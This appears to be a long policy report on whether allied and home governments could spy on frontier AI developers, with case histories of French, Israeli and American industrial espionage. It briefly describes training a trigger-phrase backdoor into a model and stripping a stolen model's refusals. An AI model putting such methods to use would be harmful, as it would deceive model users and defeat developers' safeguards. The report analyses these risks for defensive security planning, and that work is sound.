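# Allied and friendly governments as potential attackers of frontier AI developers

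## What frontier AI developers hold and which governments count as friendly

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which does much of this work through Google DeepMind, a laboratory headquartered in London. These companies plan their security mainly against hostile states, above all China. But friendly governments may also want what a developer has, and they too recruit spies, break into computers and issue secret orders. A developer's own government also has legal power over the company that few foreign states can match.

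Officials who speak about the threat in public usually mean foreigners. In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). That December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence by intercepting communications or breaking into computers, said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", without naming a country (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). A New York Times investigation listed Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, according to Prokerala's summary (2026, *US AI firms face growing spy threat*). Developers have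 hired from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

### What a developer holds

The best-known target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't monitor what they ask or close their account. The developer also trains the model to refuse some requests, but a thief with some skill can train those refusals out. A stolen copy loses value as the developer develops newer models, which the thief doesn't have.

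Training methods may keep their value longer. They include the code, the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the record of which experiments failed. Much of this is in documents and in people's heads, so an intelligence service can get some of it without accessing a server, perhaps by bugging the right meeting room.

Developers also hold test results for unreleased models. Before a launch, they measure what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. An intelligence service that reads those results learns months in advance what its own side and everyone else will soon be able to do. It also gets a list of ways around the safeguards.

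Frontier AI developers also hold their customers' conversations, which in some sense belong to other people. Users tell chatbots about their health and legal troubles, and firms and ministries paste in contracts and code. Court records document at least one American partner's interest in such data, though the company involved was a social network. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* sets out 2019 charges against two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, for passing nonpublic information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. A jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026), describes an expensive wristwatch and hundreds of thousands of dollars in payments from a Saudi contact. Law360's *Ahmad Abouammo, Petitioner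 v. United States* reports that the Supreme Court has since ruled for Abouammo on venue, holding that California was the wrong place to try him, because he was in Washington state when he sent the FBI false documents. That ruling does not change the account of the payments. An AI developer's logs could easily reveal more about a dissident than a Twitter account does.

Models can also find flaws in software, so AI developers accumulate lists of unrepaired flaws. The most valuable are zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, which intelligence services use to break into computers. A careful developer will report what its model finds, but until the maker has a fix ready, anyone who can read the developer's files can use those flaws to get into other people's systems.

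A cryptographic weakness is worse because it lies in the mathematics and may affect every product that uses the same algorithm. The home government fairly clearly wants early access to such findings. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the NSA is considering requiring that it get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking. Reuters also reported possible rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive work of this kind. A first look would serve both of the NSA's jobs, protecting American communications and reading other people's, and nobody outside the agency can tell from the proposal which of them prompted it.

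Last, a developer can alter or disable a model that others depend on. It can retrain the model, change its standing instructions, send a new version to every customer at once, or cut a customer off. If a foreign defence ministry uses a model to write its software, someone who controls the model's updates could make that software slightly less secure, train a backdoor into the model (hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain phrase in the input), or switch the service off in a crisis. Stealing the weights would not give an attacker this power. The attacker would need lasting access to the developer's live systems, or lasting influence over the people who run them.

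An intelligence service may not need to approach the developer directly for any of this. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through products or services that the target buys, and developers buy chips, cloud hosting and a great deal of software. Developers are also suppliers, so an attack could reach their customers through their models. These customers could include a ministry that would never let a foreign agency near its network but may well use a foreign company's model there.

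### Home governments and allied services

A developer's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered. A friendly government is the home government or the government of a state that has an alliance or a close intelligence partnership with the home state. The closest such partnership is the Five Eyes, which consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An allied service is an intelligence agency of a friendly state other than the home state.

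These labels depend on the developer. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is an allied foreign service to OpenAI and Anthropic, although both have London offices that are subject to British law. It is a home service to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But Alphabet, Google's parent company in California, owns DeepMind, so American legal orders can reach DeepMind through Alphabet, and in practice it answers to two home governments. GCHQ is also foreign to Mistral, whose home services are French. Britain and France are NATO allies, but France is outside the Five Eyes.

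The NSA's role also depends on where a developer is based. In its December statement, the agency promised to keep secure the technology that "American companies are building". A security officer at the French developer Mistral could fairly read "foreign intelligence services" as including the NSA.

Which governments count as friendly is a matter of judgement. Saudi Arabia belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, but it has been an American security partner for decades, and in November 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would designate it a major non-NATO ally. That status brings defence trade privileges but no promise of mutual defence. A broad definition would treat Saudi Arabia as a friendly government to American developers, but many security staff would probably prefer a narrower one that excludes it, and the choice affects how cases are counted.

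### Theft, covert access, compelled access and agreed access

When people say that a government "got into" a company, they may mean any of four things. Theft is taking a copy of something, such as weights or documents, without the company's consent. Covert access is access that the company, or all but a few people in it, doesn't know about, such as through a tap on a cable or a hidden program on an engineer's laptop. Compelled access is access that a government obtains by a legal order, often one the company is forbidden to disclose. Agreed access is access that the company grants by choice, through a contract, a joint testing programme or a quiet favour.

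Theft and covert access often go together, but a defence that works against one can be useless against the other. If a developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold its weights, copying a two-terabyte file would take about five and a half years. The same cap would barely hinder an intelligence service that wants to read a few customers' conversations a day, because text files are so small. Someone with covert access may also be able to change the developer's model, which a thief who has only a copy can't do.

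Compelled and agreed access can be hard to tell apart, as the December 2026 dispute over cryptography research shows. Media reports said that AI companies had paused their research in the field under pressure from the NSA. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was collaborating with the companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow the work. If the reports are right, the companies stopped research after hearing from an agency that was considering binding rules for the same research. They would have agreed in the legal sense, but they may not have had much choice.

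Security engineers use "attacker" for anyone whose access a system is supposed to prevent. Many people would not apply the word to a government that has a court order or was invited in, and they have a case. A company has a duty to obey a lawful order in a democracy, and the public may want the government to have that access, whether to solve a murder or to inspect a dangerous model. But a developer's systems serve several parties, who would disagree about whose access to prevent. If an American company hands over records under a secret American order, it may consider this compliance with the law, while a German hospital whose records were included would consider it a stranger reading its files, as in a break-in.

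The disagreement is therefore about consent, and whose consent counts. Calling a friendly government a *potential* attacker means only that it could gain access against the wishes of someone with a legitimate stake, not that it has done so or would be wrong to. A government's skill is a separate question. RAND, an American research institute, sorts attacks into five operational capacity tiers, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks in the tier of the same number.

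### Known cases at AI developers

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft from a frontier developer by a friendly intelligence service. The clearest proven case of espionage against a frontier developer concerns China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Prokerala, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI infrastructure, and an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

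The closest thing to a friendly-state case is an unproven one at OpenAI. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, reports that prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. These included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, many of which touched on possible trade secrets. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it saw no indication of customer data theft, according to Pandey's *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*.

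When prosecutors asked the court to hold Alfozan before trial, they alleged Saudi backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). Their grounds included Alfozan's one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October, which they claim the Saudi government booked, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles's offer to pay the entire bail, whatever the sum, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in custody, then allowed release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, citing extensive communications with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Prosecutors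 have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government. The only charge is one count of intercepting oral communications, to which Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January.

If prosecutors are right about the tickets and the bail, Saudi officials badly wanted Alfozan home, but that doesn't show that any of them asked for recordings. States help citizens in trouble abroad for many reasons, and an engineer might bug a boardroom for private reasons. Even on the broad reading of "friendly", this is an accusation of eavesdropping against one person, and whether the state had any part in it is an open question.

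How much the lack of known cases should reassure a developer depends on how often thefts of this kind become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds that a friendly service has already stolen from a frontier developer, and thinks one such theft in ten would have become public by now. With no known cases, the probability should fall from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 47%. If nine in ten would have become public, it should fall to about 9%. The lower disclosure rate seems more realistic for a competent service, since it would try to keep the theft secret and a company that discovered a friendly intruder would have reasons to keep quiet. But the lack of known cases can't raise the probability of a theft, and treating it as a sign of the spies' skill is not reasoning from evidence.

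The case for concern therefore rests on capability, motive and analogy with what friendly services have done to other technology companies. Capability and motive show only that a service could act and might want to. The analogy is stronger evidence because it draws on actual events, but it fits some of a developer's holdings better than others. Many of the well-documented operations targeted communications that a company carried or stored for other people. Customers' conversations with a chatbot are very similar to those communications, but model weights, which a company makes for itself and keeps in one file, are much less so.

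## What an allied service would gain from spying on a developer, and what it would risk

An allied government can usually get much of what a frontier developer makes without spying. It can buy access to the models, offer to test them, or ask Washington for a favour. Spying is worth something only for what those routes can't supply, and the government has to weigh that extra against the damage if the operation becomes public. Roughly, spying pays when

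G − L > p × C

where G is the value of what the operation would bring in, L is the value of the part that the government could get anyway by asking or buying, p is the chance of exposure, and C is what exposure would cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's use of a developer's best model and early news of the next one are together worth 100 units to an ally, and that a paying customer gets 90 of them. If the ally were caught spying, it would lose 200 units: 50 because the United States would end its lawful access, and 150 in intelligence sharing and trade. If the chance of exposure is one in five, spying would gain the ally 10 units over being a customer but carry an expected loss of 40, so it should stay a customer.

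Now suppose the United States cuts the ally off for the whole year, whether or not it spies. Rival models, older ones and free ones still give the ally 40 units, so spying would add 60. The expected loss falls from 40 to 30 because the ally has no lawful access left to lose, so spying now looks worthwhile. With these numbers, the gain from spying equals the expected loss if the ally expects to go without access for half the year.

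The chance of exposure matters just as much. If the ally estimates it at below one in twenty, it expects to lose less than 10 units, and spying is worthwhile even with full lawful access. Outsiders know less about this number than about any of the others. The formula also treats a government as a single careful decision-maker. In practice, an intelligence service gets the credit for the secrets, while diplomats and exporters take most of the blame, so a service left to itself will probably spy more than the formula would justify.

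### The cut-off of June 2026

Allies lost access to Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, when a US export-control order led the company to switch them off. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time and suspended the models for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Dutch government told parliament that it had received no warning. Britain asked for an exemption, but a single anonymous source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. If the source was right, even the closest intelligence partner of the United States could not get an exemption by asking.

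The politicians who spoke out mostly wanted models that no foreign government could switch off. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) collects the European remarks. In France, the former interior minister Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe made a similar complaint. The British MP Al Carns pointed to hospitals that had been piloting the model. Geert Wilders, who leads the Dutch far-right Party for Freedom, wanted Fable back and Dutch models as well. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*).

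Some of this was campaigning. Retailleau is running for president, and Carns had just resigned as armed forces minister in a row over defence spending. Officials were calmer. The Decoder reported that a European Commission spokesperson asked that emergency measures not discriminate against partners. A briefing note from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), described the direct effect on competitiveness as small for now.

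Governments then spent money and looked for other suppliers. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, would replace software from the American firm Palantir with a French rival's. He said France must not depend on partners who can turn off the "access tap" for AI, according to Modern Ghana. The switch will probably take several years, and Palantir says its contract remains in force (Landauro, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*). Lecornu also promised another €655 million for AI, according to Maddyness. Austria instead urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*).

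Canada's November budget promised Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of domestic AI computing. The country now has about 300 megawatts available, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). In July the EU invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. The events of June don't fully explain this spending, because the EU had announced its plan in February 2025. Brookings notes that the public commitment has since shrunk.

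The cut-off was short. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had eased, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access was back. On the invented numbers above, 18 days without access raises the gain from spying from 10 units to about 12.5, still well below the expected loss of nearly 40. The episode matters more for its effect on what allies expect. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that restrictions on American models would happen again (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

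### Wanting independence and wanting to steal

A stolen model would not have solved the problem these governments complained about, which is a reason to doubt that what happened in June pushed them towards theft. A government can't put stolen weights into hospitals and companies without the developer finding out. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer can train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious copy. None of these governments said it would steal a model, but that is weaker evidence, because a government planning a theft wouldn't announce it.

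That leaves the intelligence service itself and perhaps a few military units as users. Suppose they account for three tenths of the 60 units of benefit that spying would add in a year without lawful access. Theft then brings in 18 units against an expected loss of 30, so it is no longer worthwhile.

A country that is paying for a national model has far more use for a rival's code and record of failed experiments than a country that only buys access does. Stolen training methods would also be hard to detect in the finished model. Allies' push for independence may therefore make them more interested in an American developer's documents, even as it makes them less reliant on its products.

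### What a middle power could use

Canada, France and the Netherlands are middle powers with competent intelligence services but far less computing power than the United States or China. They could still use stolen weights, because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. A two-terabyte set of weights just fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Such a server draws roughly 15 kilowatts, so an intelligence service could keep a few in a basement for its analysts, though they couldn't serve a whole country.

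The benefit to the analysts is less clear. Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but few other research insights, and that they lose much of their value if free models are only months behind. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models are very cheap. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, but a middle power would struggle to exploit even that, because testing new research ideas also takes a lot of computing power.

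An unreleased model that finds zero-days would be more useful to a small service, which could run it on a few servers to find ways of breaking into other computers. Anthropic gave about 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Countries left out of such a programme have a stronger motive to steal the model.

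Early warning of what models can do needs hardly any computing power, and some allies get it lawfully. The British government told the House of Lords that its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. Testing a model doesn't reveal what the American government is about to do with it, but an ally that had read Anthropic's correspondence with Washington in early June might have found out.

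Of the things an allied service could steal from a developer, users' conversations would probably be the most useful to a middle power. Its signals intelligence staff already sift intercepted text and could start on chatbot logs immediately. An ally can ask for records in a criminal case, but it can't expect an American court to hand over the chats of a third country's diplomats. It could therefore get almost none of this material lawfully, even as a paying customer of the developer.

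An ally has the least reason to attempt sabotage. Its own ministries and companies may rely on the same model, and the United States would treat tampering as far more serious than spying. But the same hidden access can be used to read data or to alter it, so a developer that found an ally's program on its servers might not be able to tell which the ally intended.

### Custom among allies

The Five Eyes countries have a custom of not targeting one another's citizens. American surveillance law counts a US company as a "US person", so the custom may well extend to US developers. According to a draft NSA directive from 2005, the partners had come to a common understanding about this, but each reserved the right to act alone when its national interest required it. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the draft, and The Guardian reported on it in 2013.

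France, Germany and Denmark are outside that circle, where allies are more tolerant of spying on each other. *Can You Spy on Your Allies?* (Chopin, Schmitt and Trotignon, 2015), written after reports that the NSA had wiretapped French presidents, says that France and the United States spy on each other while their services cooperate well on terrorism and other shared concerns. It argues that "the United States listens to us because it can", and that spying becomes hostile only when a state uses what it hears against its ally's vital interests. American officials seem to have drawn a similar line when they caught Israel eavesdropping on nuclear talks with Iran. According to *U.S. spied on Israel snooping on U.S.-Iran nuke talks* (Hackett, 2015), Israel's use of the secrets to influence Congress bothered them more than the eavesdropping.

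In October 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, apparently since 2002. Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, and German officials sought a "no-spy" agreement with the United States but did not get one. President Obama said in 2014 that the United States had no such agreement with any country. He did promise not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, but the promise did not cover companies. German prosecutors investigated the alleged surveillance of Merkel's phone but dropped the case in 2015 for lack of evidence that would stand up in court.

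The Danish cable affair was worse in that one ally had helped spy on others. In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several European partners reported that the NSA had used its cooperation with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. According to the reports, the NSA searched traffic from internet cables that pass through Denmark, and Merkel was again among the targets. President Macron called this unacceptable between allies, but the alliance continued.

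Both affairs came to light through insiders and internal documents, years after the listening began. An operation with a 2% chance of exposure each year would have about a 20% chance of being exposed within eleven years, the time between 2002 and the Spiegel report. By then the people who approved it may well have left office.

The spying that Snowden revealed had few consequences for American intelligence agencies and more for American companies. Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when the story broke, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and that the EU's top court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending data to the United States. A small ally that spied on an American developer could not count on consequences as mild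 as those the agencies faced. Washington could respond with measures that Brookings says it could use against middle powers that merely banded together on AI, such as licence conditions on advanced chips and tighter terms in cloud contracts.

### Spying for the state and stealing for companies

American officials have long said that their agencies spy for the state and don't steal for companies. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, made this case in *Why We Spy on Our Allies*, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2000. He admitted that the United States had spied on European companies, mainly because they paid bribes to win contracts. He wrote that American officials then complained to the government whose staff were taking the bribes, and did not tip off the American competitor. He also thought most European technology wasn't worth stealing, but that reason would not protect a company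 whose technology is.

In January 2014, Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 28 made the distinction a written rule. It allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and it forbade collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage. A 2022 executive order kept that rule. In 2015 the G20 leaders, including those of Britain, France and Canada, agreed that no country should steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies compete.

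Under these rules, whether spying is allowed depends on its purpose. That works well enough for a rival's bid price, which has few uses besides winning the contract, but a frontier model has many uses. The same weights can be used to draft advertising or look for zero-days, and Britain's AI minister said in June that the most capable models now go into drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity, according to The Next Web. A service that copied a model for its own country's armed forces would not be trying to help a company compete, so the G20 wording would not forbid it.

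The rules apply more strongly if a service passes stolen training methods to a national developer, but a government could still say the theft was for defence. Mistral, for example, sells chatbots to businesses and supplies the French armed forces, so methods stolen to improve its military work would also improve its commercial products.

This problem arose with fighter aircraft before it arose with AI. In November 2020 the broadcaster DR reported that a whistleblower in Danish military intelligence had warned of NSA searches aimed at Saab and Eurofighter while Denmark was choosing a new jet. Denmark later bought the American F-35. If the report is right, the NSA may have wanted to understand allied weapons, help an American manufacturer, or both, and the searches would look the same in each case.

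Allied law is also looser than the American rule. French law lets the intelligence services protect the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 lets GCHQ act in the interests of the country's economic well-being, though later legislation allows interception warrants on that ground only where national security is also at stake. A government that regards AI as vital to its security could easily meet that condition.

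### Strain since 2025

Relations between the United States and some of its closest partners have worsened since these rules took shape. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the office of the US Director of National Intelligence had told agencies to gather more intelligence on Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that President Trump wanted to acquire. The tasks included studying its independence movement and identifying people in Greenland and Denmark who supported American aims. Denmark summoned the acting US ambassador. That December, the Danish military intelligence service, which had helped the NSA with the cables, wrote in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies.

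The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies. The June cut-off then gave allies a commercial grievance as well. Kerry wrote that it "brands allies as adversaries" and would push them to respond in kind. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States was reportedly on hold by July, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

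None of this suggests a European operation against an American developer. The Greenland order concerned American spying on an ally, and the Dutch were sharing less of their own intelligence. But the strain does reduce what an ally risks by spying, because a service that gets less intelligence from Washington has less to lose if Washington stops sharing.

Dependence on American hardware still gives allies a reason not to spy. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings, so Japan would have a great deal to lose from a quarrel. But suppose the strain in relations halves the harm an ally would suffer from exposure, from 200 units to 100. With a 20% chance of exposure, its expected loss from spying falls from 40 units to 20. A paying customer would gain only 10 units from spying to get a better model,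 so it would still hold off. Reading foreign officials' conversations might be worth 30 units, none of which the ally could get by asking. That gain exceeds the new expected loss but not the old one, so the ally would now spy on those conversations.

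## Recruited employees and stolen documents

The oldest way for an allied intelligence service to spy on a company is through its employees. They have badges and passwords, their colleagues answer their questions, and they can leave with documents or with what they remember. France and Israel have better-documented records of taking American technology this way than any other country friendly to the United States.

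### Finding, recruiting and placing employees

An intelligence service first has to find someone who can reach the secret and might hand it over. It can judge access fairly easily from job titles and conference talks, but willingness is much harder to judge because debts and grudges don't appear on a CV, and most people who have them never betray an employer. If the service guesses wrong, the person may report the approach to the company.

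Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten of the employees an intelligence service approaches agrees to help, three in ten report the approach, and the rest refuse and keep quiet. If the service keeps approaching employees, its chance of recruiting one before anyone reports it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. If it studies people first, so that four in ten agree and only one in ten reports it, the chance rises to 80%. Recruiters therefore have good reason to spend months on lunches and favours before they ask for anything secret. They don't need to do this with volunteers such as Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst who offered secrets to Israel in 1984. But the service does have to work out whether a volunteer's offer is a trap.

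The new agent then has to copy material and pass it on repeatedly without colleagues noticing a change of habits. Many operations fail at this stage because people who suddenly work late or open files unrelated to their jobs attract attention.

A service can also try to get its own candidate hired. *French Espionage*, a case study by the American security consultant Nolan, describes how this could work in France. Under a Foreign Ministry programme, graduates could choose a job abroad instead of military service. Some went to companies, and Nolan writes that they had to send home monthly reports on the technologies and manufacturing processes they saw. Other French citizens started at a French company's foreign subsidiary and then moved to a local company. Placing a candidate avoids the risk of approaching an existing employee, but the service can't choose which projects the candidate will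 work on and may wait years for anything useful. The candidate also leaves a record of earlier employers and payslips.

### Searching travellers and visiting plants

Sometimes travellers bring the documents into the intelligence service's own country. Nolan lists hidden microphones in hotel rooms and on aircraft among French methods. In *Friendly Spies*, a 1993 book about economic espionage by American allies, Peter Schweizer writes that in 1964 a French countess crept into the Paris hotel room of George Ball, a senior American diplomat, while he slept. She took papers on the American position in world trade talks, and put them back after French agents had photographed them.

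The story may be true, but Schweizer relies heavily on unnamed officials. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Spies Like These, Who Needs Enemies?*, a mostly admiring review, criticizes the book for having no footnotes or index, so readers can't judge its more intriguing claims. One is that Japan devotes 80% of its intelligence assets to obtaining economic secrets from the United States and its allies. Some of the activity Schweizer describes is also legal. For example, TIME mentions that Japan's space agency used lawyers in the United States to send NASA freedom of information requests about rockets.

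A hotel search can turn up only what the traveller brought, so a careful company sends its staff abroad with nearly empty laptops. An encrypted laptop is also of little use to a burglar without the password. Officers at a border, however, can search travellers openly. In August 2013 British police stopped David Miranda, the partner of a journalist who was reporting on Edward Snowden's documents, at Heathrow airport. They held him for almost nine hours under a counter-terrorism law and took his electronic devices.

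Customers and joint-venture partners enter a company's premises by invitation. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (Clarke, 1998) cites a 1997 American counterintelligence report that listed misconduct during visits among the most common methods of foreign economic spies. Visitors took photographs, brought unannounced guests, or abused data-exchange agreements. A host can prevent most of this with escorts and bag checks, but sales staff don't like treating customers with suspicion.

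### France

Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, in 1981 and 1982, later publicly defended its spying on American companies. He called the practice essential if France was to keep up with commerce and technology, and said that "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors" (quoted in Nolan). His statements are strong evidence that France had such a policy, since he had been in charge and gained nothing obvious by confessing, but they don't establish what any particular agent took.

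The best-known targets were IBM and Texas Instruments. In 1990 the French magazine L'Express reported that American investigators had uncovered French agents in the two companies' European offices. Nolan adds that the operations served Bull, a French computer maker that was then state-owned, and that the French government has acknowledged them. But Nolan cites no document for this, and the case study makes at least one error, dating a decision by President Mitterrand to 1968, thirteen years before he took office. No court appears to have tested the story, but given Marion's admission, it is probably true in outline.

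In 1993 a French list of intelligence targets became public in testimony to Congress. The CIA had obtained the list and warned 49 American defence companies that France was after their technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Spy Game*. Some of the companies pulled out of that year's Paris air show. The top-priority aerospace targets, which Nolan reprints, included Martin Marietta's strategic missiles, the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle, and General Dynamics' Atlas and Centaur rockets, with a note that the rockets competed with Europe's Ariane. The list therefore combined targets that would help a national industry with ordinary military ones, and the same agents could have collected intelligence on both. It is good evidence of what France wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone obtained the technology.

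A much smaller case is better documented. Marc Goldberg, a French engineer, worked at Renaissance Software, a Palo Alto start-up of just over twenty people that made risk-management software for banks. He resigned in late June 1990 and then began coming back to the office at night, which he had never done before. On Saturday 7 July, the company's president and a colleague set the computers to log every user's actions and locked away the backup tapes. On Sunday, Goldberg came in, copied the source code to tape and photocopied confidential papers, most of them unrelated to his job.

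When the managers confronted Goldberg at his apartment, he gave them some papers and a blank tape. They noticed packed suitcases, although he was not due to leave for another week, and called the police, who arrested him that night as he tried to board a flight to Paris. Goldberg pleaded guilty to two felonies in March 1991. The judge suspended a one-year jail sentence and ordered 1,000 hours of community service. By May, Goldberg was back in France to finish the service.

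The plea proves theft, but it doesn't prove that France ordered it. Nolan argues that France did, because Goldberg had come to the United States under the Foreign Ministry programme, drew French government pay and filed the monthly reports. Goldberg's first American employer was a subsidiary of Thomson-CSF, a mostly state-owned defence company. French diplomats also pressed Renaissance to drop the charges, though the consulate in San Francisco said the incident had nothing to do with the French government. The pay and the reports are stronger evidence than the diplomats' help or the choice of target, since consulates often help citizens under arrest and an engineer who planned to start a rival business would have wanted the same source code. But even the pay and the reports show only that Goldberg told the government about his work, not that it ordered him to steal.

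### Israel

Israel relied more on its position as a customer. It bought most of its American weapons through a purchasing mission in New York, which had about two hundred staff and liaison officers at many defence plants. According to Clarke, the mission's staff often knew of new technologies long before key officials in Washington did. The Justice Department tried to act against some of them over illegal purchases of technology, but in 1988 the State Department gave most of the professional staff limited diplomatic immunity.

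The typical targets Clarke lists are technology for artillery gun tubes, coatings for missile re-entry vehicles, aircraft electronics, aircraft communications systems and missile telemetry (the data a missile sends back in flight). The main source for this list is a 1996 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report, which identified Israel only as country A, concluded that no other ally spied on the United States so aggressively. Clarke's other material is uneven, ranging from indictments and an arbitration award to interviews with unnamed officials.

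The arbitration award concerned Recon/Optical, an Illinois company that made aerial surveillance equipment for the Pentagon. Its contract with Israel allowed Israeli air force officers to visit the plant. In 1986 the company's guards caught three of them taking 50,000 pages of technical documents. The officers had been passing papers to an Israeli competitor, El Op, for at least a year. Arbitrators called the conduct "perfidious" and ordered Israel to pay $3 million. Recon/Optical barely avoided bankruptcy. The stolen optics apparently helped Israel build Ofek-3, its first durable spy satellite. If so, they were worth much more to Israel than the $3 million it had to pay.

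An unnamed defence official told Clarke that Israelis waiting for a delivery of F-16 fighters in Texas had earlier been caught taking classified blueprints out of the General Dynamics plant. In response, the Israelis were given a separate building outside the plant, and Israel still received its aircraft.

Pollard's case went very differently. He passed American intelligence documents to Israel until his arrest in November 1985, pleaded guilty and received a life sentence in 1987. Clarke writes that the affair strained diplomatic relations and disrupted intelligence cooperation for some time. Israeli leaders spent decades asking for Pollard's release. Cornwell's *US accuses Israel of 'alarming, even terrifying' levels of spying* describes how opposition from American intelligence officials and the press helped to defeat the last of these requests in 2014. Pollard was paroled in November 2015,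 after thirty years. Israel admitted in 1998 that he had been its agent, so the central facts don't depend on leaks.

The evidence for the later accusations is weaker. In 2014 anonymous American officials told Newsweek that Israel was still using trade missions and joint ventures to obtain industrial and military technology. Israel's foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, called this a malicious fabrication. The officials spoke while Congress was considering whether to let Israelis enter the United States without visas, which some security agencies opposed.

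### American spying on trade talks

The United States did some of this too. In February 1995 Le Monde reported that France had asked five Americans to leave for alleged spying. Their main targets were reportedly France's positions in trade talks and its telecommunications policy. The Christian Science Monitor reported that many Americans suspected the prime minister, Édouard Balladur, of leaking the story to distract from his struggling presidential campaign. That motive may explain the timing of the story, but it doesn't disprove the spying. In March 1996 The New York Times reported that the CIA had confirmed blunders in the operation, including an affair between an undercover officer and the French official the officer was supposed to cultivate.

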